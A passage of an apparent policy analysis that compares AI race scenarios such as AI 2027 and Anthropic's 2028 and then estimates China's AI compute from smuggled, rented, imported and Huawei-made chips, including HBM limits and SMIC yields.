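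*Europe 2031: a response and call for open-ended inquiry* objects that much of the scenario's argument depends on assuming a race. A race has a single ranking, so Europe's large market and industry count only if they raise its position. The objection also applies to how most of these stories treat China. In AI 2027, a country with plenty of electricity and factories but few advanced chips is simply "behind". Dean's is the only takeover story in which those other strengths eventually decide the outcome.

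### Policy essays with the same China

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness shares most of the elements of AI 2027, including poorly guarded American labs and a Chinese state that could steal their secrets and then build quickly. He argues that the United States needs a healthy lead partly so that it has time for safety work. The essay recommends policy for Washington, and its argument does not depend on an AI takeover.

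The same goes for Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which describes two futures. Anthropic makes the Claude models, so it competes with the companies it is writing about. In the first scenario, Washington tightens the chip controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. In the second, Washington leaves the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces.

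In Anthropic's scenarios, China has talented researchers but too little compute, and it keeps up through smuggled chips, data centers abroad and distillation. The Party controls the labs. This portrayal would fit into AI 2027 with few changes, but in Anthropic's scenarios nobody loses control of the AI. The danger is that the AI works as intended and the Party uses it for automated repression and military power.

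The bad scenario is closer to the present than it first appears. Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead now, so a gap of a few months in 2028 would be only a modest gain for China. The main change would be in how much a few months are worth. (The essay's introduction goes further than the scenario itself and has Chinese companies overtaking America.)

Anthropic also argues that a close race makes AI less safe, because companies would feel pressure to release models without enough testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks the talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead.

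AI 2027 supports only half of this. A close rival makes OpenBrain reckless, but when the American lead widens in the race ending, the President sees even less reason to stop. A larger lead may make Beijing more eager to talk and Washington less eager. In Anthropic's good scenario, the lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but no American company uses it to slow down.

### Jeffrey Ding's objections

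Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied about two weeks later with *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI. He disputes seven assumptions. The most important is that transformative AI is about two years away, so whatever governments do before then will settle the competition.

Ding has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away. He points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that it would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and asks why the date is now 2028. This is a little unfair, because Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, which is compatible with Amodei's earlier dates.

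His second objection is stronger. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding's research on more than ten general-purpose technologies found that they spread much more slowly. Electricity, for example, took decades to change armed forces, and its main effects were in communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. Ding accepts that self-improving AI might be different. But he describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers had AI write all the code for a product, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up after it. A whole economy or army would have far more to reorganize.

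Ding also doubts that China would be quicker to adopt AI. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies. Lohn (2026) testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China appears to be in a different AI race from the United States, whose companies want the most capable systems regardless of cost. Anthropic partly allows for this by treating adoption as a separate front in the competition and rejecting the idea of a finish line.

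On other points Ding's case is mixed:

- Anthropic warns that if a Chinese lab had built Claude Mythos Preview, its model for finding software flaws, the Party would have had it first. Ding concedes "some validity" here, because Chinese rules on reporting vulnerabilities might apply, though he finds them ambiguous.
- He disputes that Chinese labs depend on distillation. The White House accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" distillation in April 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and in July it accused Moonshot by name, as Lawfare reported. Even if both accusations are true, they show that companies do it, not how far they would fall behind without it.
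- He doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer, and cites a model in which extra competitors reduce the danger under some conditions. That result is about the number of competitors, so it doesn't say much about the size of a lead.

A reader who admired Ding's book replied that Ding barely considers the possibility that AI could progress very rapidly by improving itself. This seems right, and it matters a lot for takeover stories. In AI 2027, the decisive change happens inside one company, whose AI speeds up its own research. That change doesn't depend on hospitals, factories or the army reorganizing first. The history of electricity is good evidence about how quickly AI will change national power, but much weaker evidence about how quickly a lab could lose control.

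Evidence from cybersecurity also gives some support to Anthropic's short window. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Attackers could presumably put such a model to use just as quickly. But this evidence comes from one organization and one kind of task, and Ding notes that the same work showed that many of Mozilla's systems were already fairly well defended.

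How useful chip controls are depends on whose timeline is right. If the next two years are decisive, slowing China down for two years is most of what Washington needs. Ding argues that if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, the drawbacks of the controls have time to build up. China may develop its own advanced chips, and suppliers may reorganize so that later controls no longer work. Dean's slow scenario has roughly that outcome, although in it China itself effectively shuts out American chips. Ding adds that tighter controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, especially if governments ever want to use chips to verify an agreement. He allows that the controls might still be worthwhile.

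## How much AI compute does China have, and how much of it is smuggled?

In AI 2027, China has 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. A note by Kokotajlo and Lifland shows the working. China starts with 1.5 million H100e in mid-2025 and has 3 million a year later. The extra 1.5 million comes from three sources:

- Smugglers bring in about 60,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, equal to 450,000 H100e.
- Huawei makes 2 million of its 910C chips, equal to 800,000 H100e.
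- Chinese companies legally buy about a million weaker chips, such as the H20, equal to 250,000 H100e.

If 3 million is 12%, the world has 25 million.

The conversion rates matter as much as the chip counts. Kokotajlo and Lifland count a 910C as 0.4 of an H100. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a chip-by-chip tally from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, counts it as nearly 0.8. At that rate, Huawei's 2 million chips would equal about 1.5 million H100s, as much as China gets from all three sources combined in AI 2027, though Huawei may not be able to make that many. The scenario uses a more generous rate for smuggled chips. It counts a GB300, which combines two processors, as 7.5 H100s, while ChinaTalk rates Nvidia's similar B200 processor at about 2.5, or about 5 for two. The higher rate for smuggled chips offsets only part of the lower rate for Huawei's.

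### China's stock at the end of 2025

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chips and models, gives the most detailed public estimate of smuggling. It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of the compute in China and 3% of the compute in the world. These fractions imply that China had about 2 million H100e and the world about 22 million, so China's share was roughly 9%. Epoch rounded both fractions, so these totals could easily be off by a tenth.

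AI 2027 gives no figure for the end of 2025, but that date is halfway between the dates of its two totals. China would have had 2.25 million H100e by then if it added the same number of chips each month, or 2.1 million if its stock grew by the same percentage each month. So the scenario was almost right about how many chips China would have, but further off about the rest of the world. If China's share was already 12% at that point in the story, the scenario's world total was 18 or 19 million H100e, a few million less than Epoch's figures imply.

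The range for China's share is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch's figures imply about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production. Adding smuggled compute gives China about 7% of the world's total on the low estimate of smuggling and about 13% on the high one. AI 2027's 12% is therefore possible but near the top of the range.

A few American companies have far more AI compute than all of China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, or about 15 million H100 equivalents. All the smuggled chips in China together provided about as much compute as the American developer xAI had at the time.

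### Two ways to count smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, once from the points where chips leave the legitimate trade and once from the market where dealers sell them in China. A smuggled chip has to pass through both, so the two totals should roughly agree.

For the first estimate, the researchers listed twelve alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, involving a total of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nearly 90% of that. The researchers then reduced the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have arrived. They allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

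Their median guess is that known cases cover 25% of smuggled chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. They based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. They expect chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier deals. This gives a median estimate of about 530,000 H100e smuggled.

The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters can find dealers fairly easily because dealers need customers and Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that the United States has restricted. For 2024, Epoch assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of about 700,000 H100e.

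The final estimate of 660,000 averages the two, with more weight on the documented cases. Its interval is narrower than that of either estimate, partly because averaging random draws from two distributions narrows the result. That may make the final estimate look more certain than it is, because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, and reporters' access to smugglers affects both.

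Trade statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100e. Some of the servers may have been ordinary ones, but the estimate also leaves out smuggling by other routes.

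Estimates of smuggling have risen as more cases have become public. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimated that smugglers had probably moved tens of thousands of powerful Nvidia chips, when about a million chips a year were arriving legally. Epoch's newer estimate for 2024 alone is 169,000 chips. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public. Epoch's median for 2025 is higher, at 480,000, mostly because it assumes that more of the chips were new.

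AI 2027's smuggling forecast of 450,000 H100e falls between the two estimates for 2025, though it covers a slightly later twelve-month period.

### Why published shares run from 5% to 15%

ChinaTalk tried to count every chip that Chinese companies could use. Its total is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million:

- legal imports: about 460,000
- smuggled chips: about 452,000
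- domestic chips, mostly Huawei's: about 904,000
- chips that Chinese companies rent abroad: about 1,026,000

Without the rented chips, the total is 1.8 million, close to Epoch's implied 2 million. Most of the apparent disagreement is about whether to count chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, such as Malaysia.

| Estimate | Date | China's compute | Smuggled | World total | China's share |
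|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Mid-2026 | 3M H100e | 450,000 in one year | 25M | 12% |
| AI 2027, interpolated | End of 2025 | 2.1M to 2.25M | Not given | 18M to 19M | 12%, if constant |
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | About 2M | 660,000 | About 22M | About 9% |
| ChinaTalk, chips in China only | About the end of 2025 | 1.8M | 452,000 | 20M | 9% |
| ChinaTalk, with rented chips | About the end of 2025 | 2.8M | 452,000 | 20M | 14% |

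The world total changes too, so two shares are comparable only if their world totals come from the same date. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a total of just over 15 million in January. ChinaTalk's 1.8 million is 12% of that total, the same share as in AI 2027, but only 8% of 22 million.

In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimated China's compute from demand. He calculated that Chinese companies would need at least 558,000 H100e to train their models and serve their users. Assuming that the whole fleet is busy 20% of the time, he arrived at a total of 2.8 million, the same as the chip count. ChinaTalk describes the agreement as encouraging, but the 20% comes from conversations and other people's guesses, and using 30% would give 1.9 million.

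According to a Chinese government speech that a ChinaTalk reader pointed to, the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop (a million billion operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic and two in 8-bit. If the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, as is usual in Chinese statistics, China had about 1.6 million H100e. That is a little below the American estimates, and Chinese officials may not have counted every smuggled chip.

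Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers gave China a share of about 15%. The dataset covers only the clusters researchers could identify, a minority of the world's, and it predates much of the American construction in 2025. The forecast behind Europe 2031 puts China at around 5%, measured in H100e. That figure is later, and China's share would have fallen if American companies kept adding chips faster than Chinese ones during 2026. But a drop from 9% to 5% in less than a year would be steep, so the sources of those two figures probably also count differently.

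None of these measures shows how well the chips work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, but only as measured by the chips' rated speed.

### How smuggled chips reach China

In most of the American prosecutions, the smugglers buy the chips legally and then send them to prohibited destinations. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes legitimate-looking companies, false labels and shipments through Southeast Asia.

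The largest case involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors say that the employees sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which ordered far more than it could store or use, and that brokers then sent most of them to China. The indictment gives details for only $510 million of servers, which allegedly reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion arrived.

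Other cases are much smaller. A plea deal in the Hao Global case covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Another prosecution, involving Janford Realtor, concerns 400 A100s, an older chip, equivalent to 126 H100s. By late 2026 the American government had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

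Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is harder to classify. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI uses the gap of 50,000 as its upper estimate of how many went to China. Megaspeed also rented much of its equipment to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, and renting was widely thought to be legal.

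American investigators began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The Commerce Department waited until November 2026 to put it and six other companies on the Entity List (Stanciuc 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and faces no charges. One of the other six companies is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which calls that listing "erroneous".

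Tighter controls can also make smuggling more profitable. When Washington halted sales of the H20 in 2025, dealers smuggled more than $1 billion of restricted chips into China in about three months, according to a *Financial Times* investigation that Epoch AI cites. The B200 was the most popular. Prices suggest that supply still falls well short of demand. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

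Researchers have also looked for traces of banned chips in the models themselves. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study in which leading Chinese open-weight models showed numerical patterns typical of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. This supports American claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained on such chips. But the study can't establish where the chips were, and a company could have rented them abroad.

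Smuggled chips are also scattered. Reporters found many dealers who sold dozens of chips a month, and one who described typical orders of 200 to 300. Nvidia won't repair smuggled equipment, and ChinaTalk doubts that all of it works well in large clusters. In AI 2027, the Chinese state avoids scattering new chips by pooling them at the Centralized Development Zone.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

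A Chinese company can use chips without bringing them into China by renting time in a data center in Malaysia, training a model there and downloading the weights.

For years, American law seemed to allow companies to rent computing capacity to Chinese firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export because the seller transferred nothing physical or technical, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In October 2023 the Bureau barred shipments to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not say whether this covered renting computing capacity to such an entity. Southeast Asian countries then became some of the largest importers of advanced chips. The Bureau now argues that the 2023 rule always banned such rentals, a claim that National Law Review's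 *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks.

ChinaTalk puts the rented total at about a million H100 equivalents, which would make renting the largest source of Chinese compute. This estimate is also the least certain, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for TikTok's owner, ByteDance. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gets a similar result from the supply side, finding that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add over 60% to China's compute.

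Sources disagree about whether Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk thinks they mostly can't, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected that this delay hardly matters for training, and that China's own restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The objection seems right, since the chips in a training run mainly need fast connections to one another.

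The American rule of November 2026 threatens this whole supply. National Law Review explains that it covers chips already in place as well as new ones, so a foreign data center needs authorization if it starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies. Operators that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days. The Vanguard USA reports that the rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, so a company like ByteDance could still rent chips to recommend videos. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

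AI 2027 does not count rented chips in its total for China. It therefore understates China's compute in 2025 and 2026, when the country could use perhaps 50% more chips than the scenario gives it. But rented chips would be of little use to the scenario's China in 2027, because its leaders want everything at one guarded site and the US government could cut off access. Chinese companies would still keep any models they had trained on rented chips before the cutoff.

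### Legal imports and Beijing's restrictions

The H20 was the main AI chip that China imported legally until April 2025. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s for nearly $18 billion. These added only about 220,000 H100e, so the companies paid around $80,000 for each H100's worth of processing power. They were presumably paying for the H20's memory, which H100e doesn't measure.

When the United States allowed H20 sales again, China restricted imports of the chip. The same thing happened on a larger scale with the H200, which has about as much processing power as an H100. After President Trump agreed to sales in December 2025, the United States approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

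People on both sides of the export-control debate expected large exports of H200s to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. A more cautious forecast was that H200s would supply about 60% of the compute China acquired in 2026. But in July a senior American official still described exports as "minimal".

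Beijing was the main obstacle to H200 imports. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should prefer Chinese chips for running models. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that, even then, most of each company's American allowance, which may be as high as 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

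The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would add about 30% to China's stock of AI compute at the end of 2025, and they equal nearly all the smuggled compute in Epoch's central estimate. But the figure, which CNA attributes to two unnamed people, is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October. That would be about 65,000 H200s at $37,000 each, roughly what one cost in a grey-market server a year ago, or 130,000 at half that price. Nvidia may have recorded other sales elsewhere, or the stockpile may be smaller than reported.

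Beijing is cautious about American chips because Washington could cut off the supply. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a Chinese debate that is largely about this risk. The ban, reversal, fee and tariff of 2025 and 2026 could only have strengthened the concern. In AI 2027, the Chinese government never turns away advanced chips that its companies want to buy.

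China probably fell short of the scenario's total of 3 million H100e in mid-2026 because it had not received large deliveries of H200s. It would have needed to add about a million H100e in six months. The forecast that gave H200s a 60% share put additions from all sources at only around 800,000 H100e for the whole year, and most of those H200s had not arrived by the summer. China could have come close only if rented chips are counted.

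Beijing may be less opposed to weaker American chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the American limits, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. These are only orders so far, and either government could still stop them. AI 2027 expected about a million legal imports in a year.

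## Can Huawei and SMIC make up the shortfall?

In AI 2027, China's own chips are about three years behind the best chips designed in the US and made in Taiwan. In Romeo Dean's April 2025 compute supplement to the scenario, China produces these weaker chips in large quantities, but its four big internet companies' share of the world's AI compute still slips from 9% to 8% by the end of 2027. China as a whole stays at around 12% or 13%. The gap in the amount of compute still grows, because the supplement projects that the world's stock will increase tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027.

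### The dispute over AI 2027's figures

Soon after AI 2027 appeared, critics objected that the supplement leaves China out of its estimate of global chip production. They are right about that estimate, which models TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors, and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory maker, and assumes that the rest of the market will follow similar trends. The critics pointed to the CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 linked Ascend chips that Huawei announced a week after the scenario came out.

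Defenders of the forecast replied that its estimate of China's stock already included domestic chips. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project added that CloudMatrix needs about twice as much processor and memory silicon as Nvidia's equivalent to do the same work. American companies were also spending four to five times as much on AI chips as Chinese companies were. Together, these figures imply that American companies were buying roughly eight to ten times as much computing power a year.

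The supplement counted Chinese chips but didn't explain how China would make them. That makes its Chinese figures hard to check, and the details matter because China's problems differ a lot between production steps.

### From wafer to finished system

An AI chip starts as part of a silicon wafer about 30 centimetres across.

1. A factory prints the processor circuits on the wafer and cuts it into rectangular pieces called dies.
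2. Some of the dies have defects and don't work. The share that do is the yield.
3. A memory maker stacks memory dies on top of one another to make HBM.
4. A packaging plant mounts the processor dies and the HBM side by side on a base with very fine wiring.
5. The chip company links many finished chips with fast connections, and supplies the software that divides work among them.

SMIC does most of the first step for Huawei, and CXMT is the main Chinese hope for the third. SMIC's technology limits how good each chip can be, and the supply of HBM currently limits how many chips Huawei can finish. China is stronger at the last two steps.

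### Processor dies

SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI's 2026 analysis of Huawei. TSMC's process for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, fits about 224 million. SMIC can't buy the most advanced printing machines, so it prints its finest layers in several passes on older ones, which is slow and adds chances for error. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5 nm process this decade (smaller numbers mean denser chips), and TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense throughout.

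Large dies suffer most from a process with many defects. If defects land on the wafer at random, the chance that a die escapes all of them is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI's example is a Huawei phone processor of 137 mm² with an assumed yield of 70%, which works out at one defect for every 384 mm². With the same defects:

- A 665 mm² die has a yield of 18%. A wafer has room for about 106 of them, so about 19 work.
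- A 400 mm² die has a yield of 35%. A wafer has room for about 176, so about 62 work.

The smaller die holds less circuitry, but the wafer still produces twice as much working silicon. This is probably why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² in the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, to two of about 400 mm² in the new Ascend 950. SMIC's real yields are not public, but Epoch AI reported in 2025 that they were below 50% for 7 nm chips, compared with 90% at TSMC.

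For two years Huawei largely avoided this problem by getting its dies from TSMC, in breach of the export controls. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the total at more than 2.9 million dies. Huawei ordered through front companies, and TSMC thought it was supplying a Chinese firm called Sophgo. After the dies were found to match Huawei's chips, TSMC stopped shipments and told the authorities. TSMC says it followed the rules. Each 910C chip needs two dies, so the stock was enough for at most 1.45 million chips. Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about June 2026.

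They did not expect SMIC to hold Huawei back after that. They conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Even at the 18% yield in the example, 20,000 wafers a month would give about 4.5 million working dies a year, enough for more than 2 million 910Cs. Huawei is also equipping its own factories. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

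Export controls have hindered SMIC's technical progress more than its expansion. Japan and the Netherlands often adopt new American restrictions six months late or not at all, and Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of equipment.

### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is a much tighter limit. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. In the weeks between, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, according to Patel and colleagues. Including earlier shipments and those from other suppliers, China built up about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Smugglers brought in more, partly by shipping non-functional chips that had HBM attached.

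Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of HBM in 2026. After that it will depend on smuggling and on CXMT, which has only recently started to make HBM in quantity. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make over 5 million with unlimited HBM. Beijing also seems to see HBM as the main constraint. In trade talks in 2025 it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but did not ask for access to TSMC or for better lithography machines.

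CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM in late 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects that number to rise to 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. But Huawei has to share the output with Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese chip designers.

Huawei has partly got round the shortage by designing a chip that doesn't need HBM. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor dies:

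- The 950PR, which went into mass production in early 2026, probably uses a slower and more plentiful kind of memory. It moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second, half as much as the 910C. Huawei intends it for the stage in which a model reads a prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little movement of data.
- The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has HBM and moves 4 terabytes a second. It is for the stage in which the model writes its answer, when the chip has to read the weights from memory over and over.

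Both chips are weak by Nvidia's standards. The 950DT does about half as many 8-bit calculations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 in 4-bit calculations. If the 950DT costs about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 does 3.4 times as many 4-bit calculations a second per dollar but has the same memory speed per dollar. The AI Futures Project's factor of two falls between those two ratios.

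### How many chips Huawei makes

Public estimates of Huawei's output have risen a lot. In July 2025, Epoch AI cited reports of 200,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and a target of 400,000 for 2025. Two months later, Patel and colleagues put the figures at 507,000 for 2024 and 805,000 for 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations showed that Huawei would fall behind even under deliberately generous assumptions.

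| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | Computing power compared with Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, July 2025 | 400,000 (reported target) | Not given | Not given |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | Under 1 million without more foreign HBM | Not given |
| Council on Foreign Relations, generous case | 800,000 | 2 million | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% in 2026, or 6% at the extreme |

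Epoch AI based its median estimate for 2026 on the memory available for each kind of chip. It estimates that Huawei will make 750,000 of its 950PR chips without HBM, 430,000 of its 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 320,000 of its 950DTs, 240,000 with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM. Together these would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's own output. About a third of Huawei's chips would still depend on foreign memory.

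Patel and colleagues predicted that, without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models and for serving them on a large scale. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei instead nearly doubled its output, mainly because it was willing to ship a chip with slower memory. A total in H100e doesn't show how useful those 750,000 chips are.

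Huawei's revenue is a reason for some caution about the totals. The company expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Divided among 1.5 million chips, $12 billion is $8,000 each, half the price of the older and weaker 910B. Huawei may keep many chips for its own cloud business or give large discounts, but it may also be making fewer than Epoch AI thinks.

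AI 2027's forecast that Huawei would produce 2 million 910C chips between mid-2025 and mid-2026 was too high, but the scenario counted them as only 800,000 H100 equivalents. Using Epoch AI's chip speeds, Huawei's output is about 550,000 H100 equivalents for 2025, and the average for 2025 and 2026 is about 700,000. The scenario was close on computing power and, if anything, slightly overestimated China's. Critics fairly complained that it neglected Chinese production, but this did not make its estimate too low.

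The scenario's figure for August 2027, 10% of the world's compute, looks harder for China to reach. The supplement puts the world total at roughly 60 to 80 million H100e, so China would need 6 to 8 million. It had about 2 million at the end of 2025, and Huawei would add only about 1.5 million by August 2027 at its 2026 pace. The rest would have to come from imports, smuggling and smaller Chinese chipmakers.

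### Packaging and very large systems

China is strong in chip packaging. Foreign chip companies have sent this work to firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. Huawei needs their help because it plans for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to have four times the performance of the Ascend 950, and SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger packages are more likely to fail during assembly, and each failure wastes more good silicon.

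Huawei is most competitive at linking chips together. Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips in one rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of the weaker 910C chips across 16 racks. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in the last quarter of 2026 with up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. On paper it has about 17 times the computing power of a 72-chip rack of Nvidia B300s, but it uses 114 times as many chips.

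The comparison makes Huawei's system look better than it is, because the two networks work differently. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed at once. The chips in CloudMatrix 384 can do this too, but at less than half the speed. Those in the SuperPoD can't, because traffic between distant chips passes through several layers of shared links and may be delayed. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how severe the delays are.

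The hardware gap may hardly matter for some work. Many recent models consist of many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips leaves each chip with less to store, and the messages between chips are tiny. Good software can also keep most traffic between neighbouring chips. But Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips when they can get them. As more of them have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, they will find faults that Huawei can fix, so the software gap could close faster than the hardware gap.

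The Council on Foreign Relations thinks Huawei is unlikely to build CloudMatrix or the SuperPoD in large numbers, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. A single SuperPoD uses as many chips as 21 CloudMatrix systems.

### Huawei's plans to 2031

Huawei plans to release a new Ascend chip every year, ending with the 990 in 2030. Even if the chips meet their published specifications, Epoch AI expects the gap with Nvidia to grow. It projects that Nvidia's best chip will be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, up from about 7 times in 2026. The 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. That is a lag of four years, compared with three in AI 2027.

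Huawei's future output of AI chips depends on how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it can get. Using only Chinese HBM, it could make the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100s a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times that much HBM, which would cost over $40 billion, it would reach 11%.

By 2028 memory won't be Huawei's only problem. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as China can make for Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. By 2028 its lead in memory falls to 11 times, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte rises to 9 times. Nvidia's lead in total computing power is the product of the two, or about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Measured by memory speed, the 2028 gap is only about 32 times. CXMT can close much of the gap in memory supply by building factories, but closing the gap in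 computing power per gigabyte depends on SMIC and Huawei's designers.

Huawei and SMIC's long-term answer is LogicFolding, Huawei's name for stacking one layer of processor circuits on top of another. By 2031, Huawei wants two stacked 5 nm-class dies to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. Huawei reports a 54% gain in density for its 2026 phone chip, which has two layers only in its most critical parts.

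AI chips are much harder to stack. If a manufacturer bonds dies without testing them first, a pair works only when both dies do. In the earlier example, about half of all pairs would work for the phone chip, and 12% for 400 mm² dies. Testing first avoids much of this waste, but heat and alignment are still problems. China can at least buy most of the bonding machines, because the export controls don't cover them. Nvidia expects to stack much denser dies in 2028, two years before the first Ascend with LogicFolding is due.

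### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

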